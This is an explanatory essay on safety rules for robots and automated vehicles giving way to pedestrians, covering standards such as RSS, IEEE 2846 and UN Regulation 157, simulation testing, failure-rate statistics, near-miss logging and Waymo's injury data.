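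Stopping can be dangerous for some robots. Cutting the power to an industrial arm engages its brakes, but a two-legged robot without power falls over and could land on the person it stopped for. An ISO working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. The corridor rule's "v = 0" would not work for these robots either, and would have to become something like "stays upright and within half a metre of the same spot".

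### What a car may assume about people

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It has much the same parts as the corridor rule. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the car is closer to another road user than a formula allows. The car then has a fixed response time, after which it must brake at no less than a stated rate until the distance is safe again. RSS also treats right of way as something others give, so a car with priority must still give way to a person who has already stepped out.

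The formula assumes that other people stay within reasonable limits. If a pedestrian exceeds them, the car is not responsible for the collision under RSS, but it must still avoid the collision if it can do so without causing another.

The choice of limits therefore matters a great deal. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, sets out which "reasonably foreseeable" movements a developer has to consider. For each kind of road user, it lists the properties that need a stated assumption, such as a pedestrian's top speed or how fast they can change direction, but it leaves the numbers to developers and regulators. Two developers could both follow the standard while assuming different top speeds for a pedestrian, one 1.6 m/s and the other 3 m/s, and only the second developer's robot would stop in time for a running child.

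Traffic law separates who has priority from the driver's duty to take care. Under California's Vehicle Code, drivers must yield to pedestrians in crosswalks, and pedestrians may not suddenly step in front of a car that is too close to stop. But drivers must still take due care when a pedestrian makes a mistake. Since 2022, Britain's Highway Code has asked drivers to give way to people waiting to cross at a junction. This rule can apply before the pedestrian has moved, so a car can't follow it just by forecasting collisions.

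### Driverless-vehicle rules in late 2026

UN Regulation No. 157 already covers automated lane-keeping. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", according to the text on the legal database Lexploria. A much broader regulation on automated driving, No. 185, is not yet in force. Under the notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

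Under a closely related UN text, quoted in the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must aim to make unavoidable collisions less severe. That second duty would have applied in Tempe, where Uber's car did not brake hard because it could no longer avoid the woman. But the text sets no numerical performance requirements. According to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. An annex to No. 185 does list pedestrian behaviours.

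The general standard in No. 185 is the safety of a "competent and careful" human driver. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply that concept, and no approach is presumed better than another. This flexibility makes sense for rules that cover motorways and school streets in dozens of countries. It also means the manufacturer writes the rule for giving way, and an inspector judges whether the argument for it is convincing. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment.

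Anticipation is a particular gap in testing. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed a requirement for anticipatory behaviour in draft European rules but complained that the rules included no explicit assessment of it. Anticipation is also the unresolved issue in the Santa Monica collision.

Great Britain uses nearly the same standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government published draft principles in June in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). They cover how a vehicle anticipates hazards and interacts with other road users, so the vehicle should be ready for a pedestrian to step unexpectedly. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, lists compliance with traffic law and the Highway Code as the first of the ten principles. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA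 (2026), the statement of principles will go to Parliament in 2027.

The government found no clear definition of "careful and competent" driving in the responses to its earlier call for evidence, and members of the public in its workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. The consultation mentions one way to make it concrete, which the Dutch vehicle authority is considering. It would compare automated lane-keeping with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, who can fail someone for not slowing down beside a school.

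California has the most enforceable rules of the three, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a moving violation, which would include failing to yield at a crosswalk. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV then investigates and, as The Washington Times (2026) reports, can restrict, suspend or revoke the operating permit if the manufacturer can't fix the problem.

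The notice carries no fine. Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of driverless vehicles, argues in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens afterwards. He seems right, but the system also depends on a police officer seeing the violation.

California sets precise time limits for emergencies, such as requiring a company to direct its cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. When a pedestrian appears unexpectedly, the car is subject to ordinary traffic law, which requires "due care" without a numerical limit.

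### Proofs and simulated people

A proof can show that the software permits only movements that obey the rule, however a person moves within the stated limits. It covers more cases than any number of trials could, but it applies to a model of the robot, not to its real brakes and sensors.

Simulation can include more of the robot's actual software, but the result depends heavily on how the simulated people behave. Santjoko and colleagues tested one navigation method in two kinds of crowd. The robot collided in 2.8% of runs when people ignored it and in none when they reacted to it, so a developer who simulated only people who reacted would have missed the problem.

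An alternative is to replay recordings of real people, but a recorded person can't respond when the robot gives way. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained a network by having it drive a simulated car among road users that replayed recordings, reacted to the car, or did a mixture of both. When the car updated its plan once a second, it collided in 2.24% of six-second runs after training with replayed traffic, 2.10% with reacting traffic and 2.00% with the mixture.

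Those differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence for any of the three. Including any simulation in the training made a clearer difference. A network trained only on fixed recordings collided in 2.74% of runs. At a busy intersection in Frankfurt, the mixture reduced collisions from 10.1% to 2.1%.

Training with simulated traffic that reacted reduced collisions in the first second by more than 23%, but in the last two seconds the network trained on replayed traffic had fewer. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their simulated road users drifted or became passive after a few seconds. A robot tested among simulated people with the same fault would look safer than it is.

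The study's final tests used only replayed traffic, because otherwise the car's mistakes couldn't have been separated from the simulator's. Replay is a sensible way to compare networks, and it can show whether the corridor robot stops for a pedestrian within 0.6 seconds. But only a simulation in which people react can show whether the person then goes first, waits or steps around the robot, and whether the robot sets off at the wrong moment. A developer could therefore use replay to test the first two clauses of the rule and simulated people who react to test the third and fourth. The study mainly concerned traffic, so its collision rates don't carry over to corridors.

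Developers can address some of the doubt about simulated people by varying how they behave. In *PopNavShift* (2026), each simulated pedestrian has an adjustable reaction delay and willingness to yield. Pedestrians who foresee a conflict within four seconds slow down as the robot approaches, but they slow less if it has almost stopped, so that they can go first. The corridor robot should meet its 0.6-second limit at every setting, including with people who never yield, because a robot that passes only with cooperative pedestrians is relying on them to avoid the collision.

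The pedestrians in a test should also behave realistically. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) compared a scripted pedestrian with one based on human crossing decisions. Like real people, the human-like pedestrian was more willing to cross when the car would take longer to arrive, and the car braked abruptly less often than with the scripted one. According to the paper, unrealistic pedestrians can exaggerate dangers or hide real ones.

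A simulator's definition of a collision also needs checking against the rule. *SidewalkBench* (2026), a set of tests for pavement robots, includes a scripted pedestrian who crosses the robot's path, forcing it to yield. It represents each pedestrian as a cylinder with a radius of 0.3 metres, which is reasonable for testing navigation. But the corridor rule allows for an arm reaching 0.8 metres from the middle of the body, so a robot could brush someone's hand and still pass the test.

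### Counting encounters

In real encounters, the basic question is how many the robot needs without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

f ≈ 3/n

Three hundred encounters without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million such encounters. One robot meeting a hundred people a day would need 82 years to reach that number. A fleet of a thousand could do it in a month, but a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million encounters.

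The encounters also have to be independent and typical, so repeated meetings with the same staff count for much less.

A software update may restart the count, since the three million encounters were recorded with the old version. With monthly updates, even the thousand robots would only just finish before the next one. How much of the evidence still applies depends on what changed. If the update affects only the forecaster, the evidence that the robot stops at 2.5 metres still holds, because that part of the trigger doesn't use the forecast. This is a strong practical reason to keep the distance trigger in separate software that rarely changes. For behaviour the update could affect, a developer can run old sensor recordings through both versions and look closely at the encounters where their decisions differ.

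California requires manufacturers of ordinary-sized vehicles to complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing, which is too short a distance to show that a car is safe. If a car injured no pedestrians in that distance, the formula would only show that it injures fewer than one per 17,000 miles, which is not much more than an average American motorist drives in a year. The miles help find faults, but the evidence for safety has to come from elsewhere, and California also requires a structured safety case.

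Staged trials can test a robot's response to a rare event in far fewer encounters than ordinary operation would need. Suppose someone steps out of a side doorway in front of the robot in one encounter out of 1,000. A developer stages this 300 times, with a padded dummy on a rail, and the robot stops in time every time. Its failure rate in that situation is then below 1%, so such failures occur in fewer than one encounter in 100,000. Showing this in ordinary operation would take 300,000 encounters. However, the result depends on the estimate of one in 1,000 being accurate, and developers can't stage a situation that nobody has thought of.

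### Overrides and near misses

Most failures to give way injure nobody, so a problem can show up in the logs long before it shows up in the injury figures. The corridor robot should record each time its trigger became true, how long it took to stop, and whether the safety filter overrode the planner. If overrides double after an update, something has probably gone wrong with the planner or the forecaster, even if nobody has been hurt.

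Overrides may become less frequent because the planner has improved or because the sensors have started missing people. Testers can't tell which from the robot's own log, but they could if they ran a ceiling camera for a few days.

Some evidence suggests that near-miss measures can identify dangerous driving. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in recordings of people driving. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. These results support logging near misses more than they support any particular threshold, because a measure that works for following another car may not work for a pedestrian stepping out from the side.

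Reporting rules in the United States mostly cover crashes. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, federal reports must include cases where a driverless car strikes a pedestrian, but need not include cases where it makes one jump back onto the kerb. California's new rules also require data on hard braking and stranded vehicles. Hard braking is an awkward measure, however, because it is sometimes the right response. A company under pressure to reduce the number could end up with something like Uber's one-second delay in braking.

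### Injuries to pedestrians

Waymo has the largest published record. Its June report (Waymo, 2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles in five areas up to the end of March 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving any reported injury than human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries. Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An earlier peer-reviewed comparison, which Waymo published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found 92% fewer such crashes over 56.7 million miles.

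The comparison multiplies human drivers' rate of such crashes by the miles Waymo drove, then compares the result with Waymo's actual number. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. Waymo's data page reports 87 fewer pedestrian crashes, a 93% reduction, which implies that about 94 were expected and six or seven happened. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 98% through chance alone. Even 85% would be a large improvement, and I see no plausible error in the benchmark that would erase it.

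Most of the criticisms limit how far the result extends. Analysts cited by Quartz note that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The UK consultation adds that the findings come from one operator and may not hold for others. Deaths are also too rare to compare. The US has about one road death per 80 million miles driven, and roughly a sixth of those killed are pedestrians, so 220 million miles of human driving would be expected to result in fewer than one pedestrian death.

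The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that the cars are safer than average driving, which matters most for public health, but not that they meet the "careful and competent" standard in the British and UN rules. To show that, Waymo would need to compare its cars with attentive drivers, as it did for the Santa Monica collision.

### Why few injuries do not show that the rule was followed

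In Texas, for example, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, whether or not a child seems likely to cross. Austin's school district counted at least 19 occasions in late 2025 on which Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped bus. Waymo recalled its software that December. It reported no injuries from the violations, so injury statistics don't distinguish them from correct stops.

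A robot can also follow the corridor rule perfectly and still hurt a child who runs at 3 m/s, because the rule is based on a speed of 1.6 m/s. An injury is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the robot broke the rule.

People also make up for a robot's failures by stepping back. Suppose the corridor robot fails to stop in one of every 100 encounters, and people get out of its way in 999 of every 1,000 failures. At 100 encounters a day, it breaks the rule about once a day but injures somebody only about once in 1,000 days. A developer who waited for injuries would probably need years to notice the problem. Checking every encounter against the rule, with a ceiling camera to record people the robot fails to detect, would very likely reveal it within three days.
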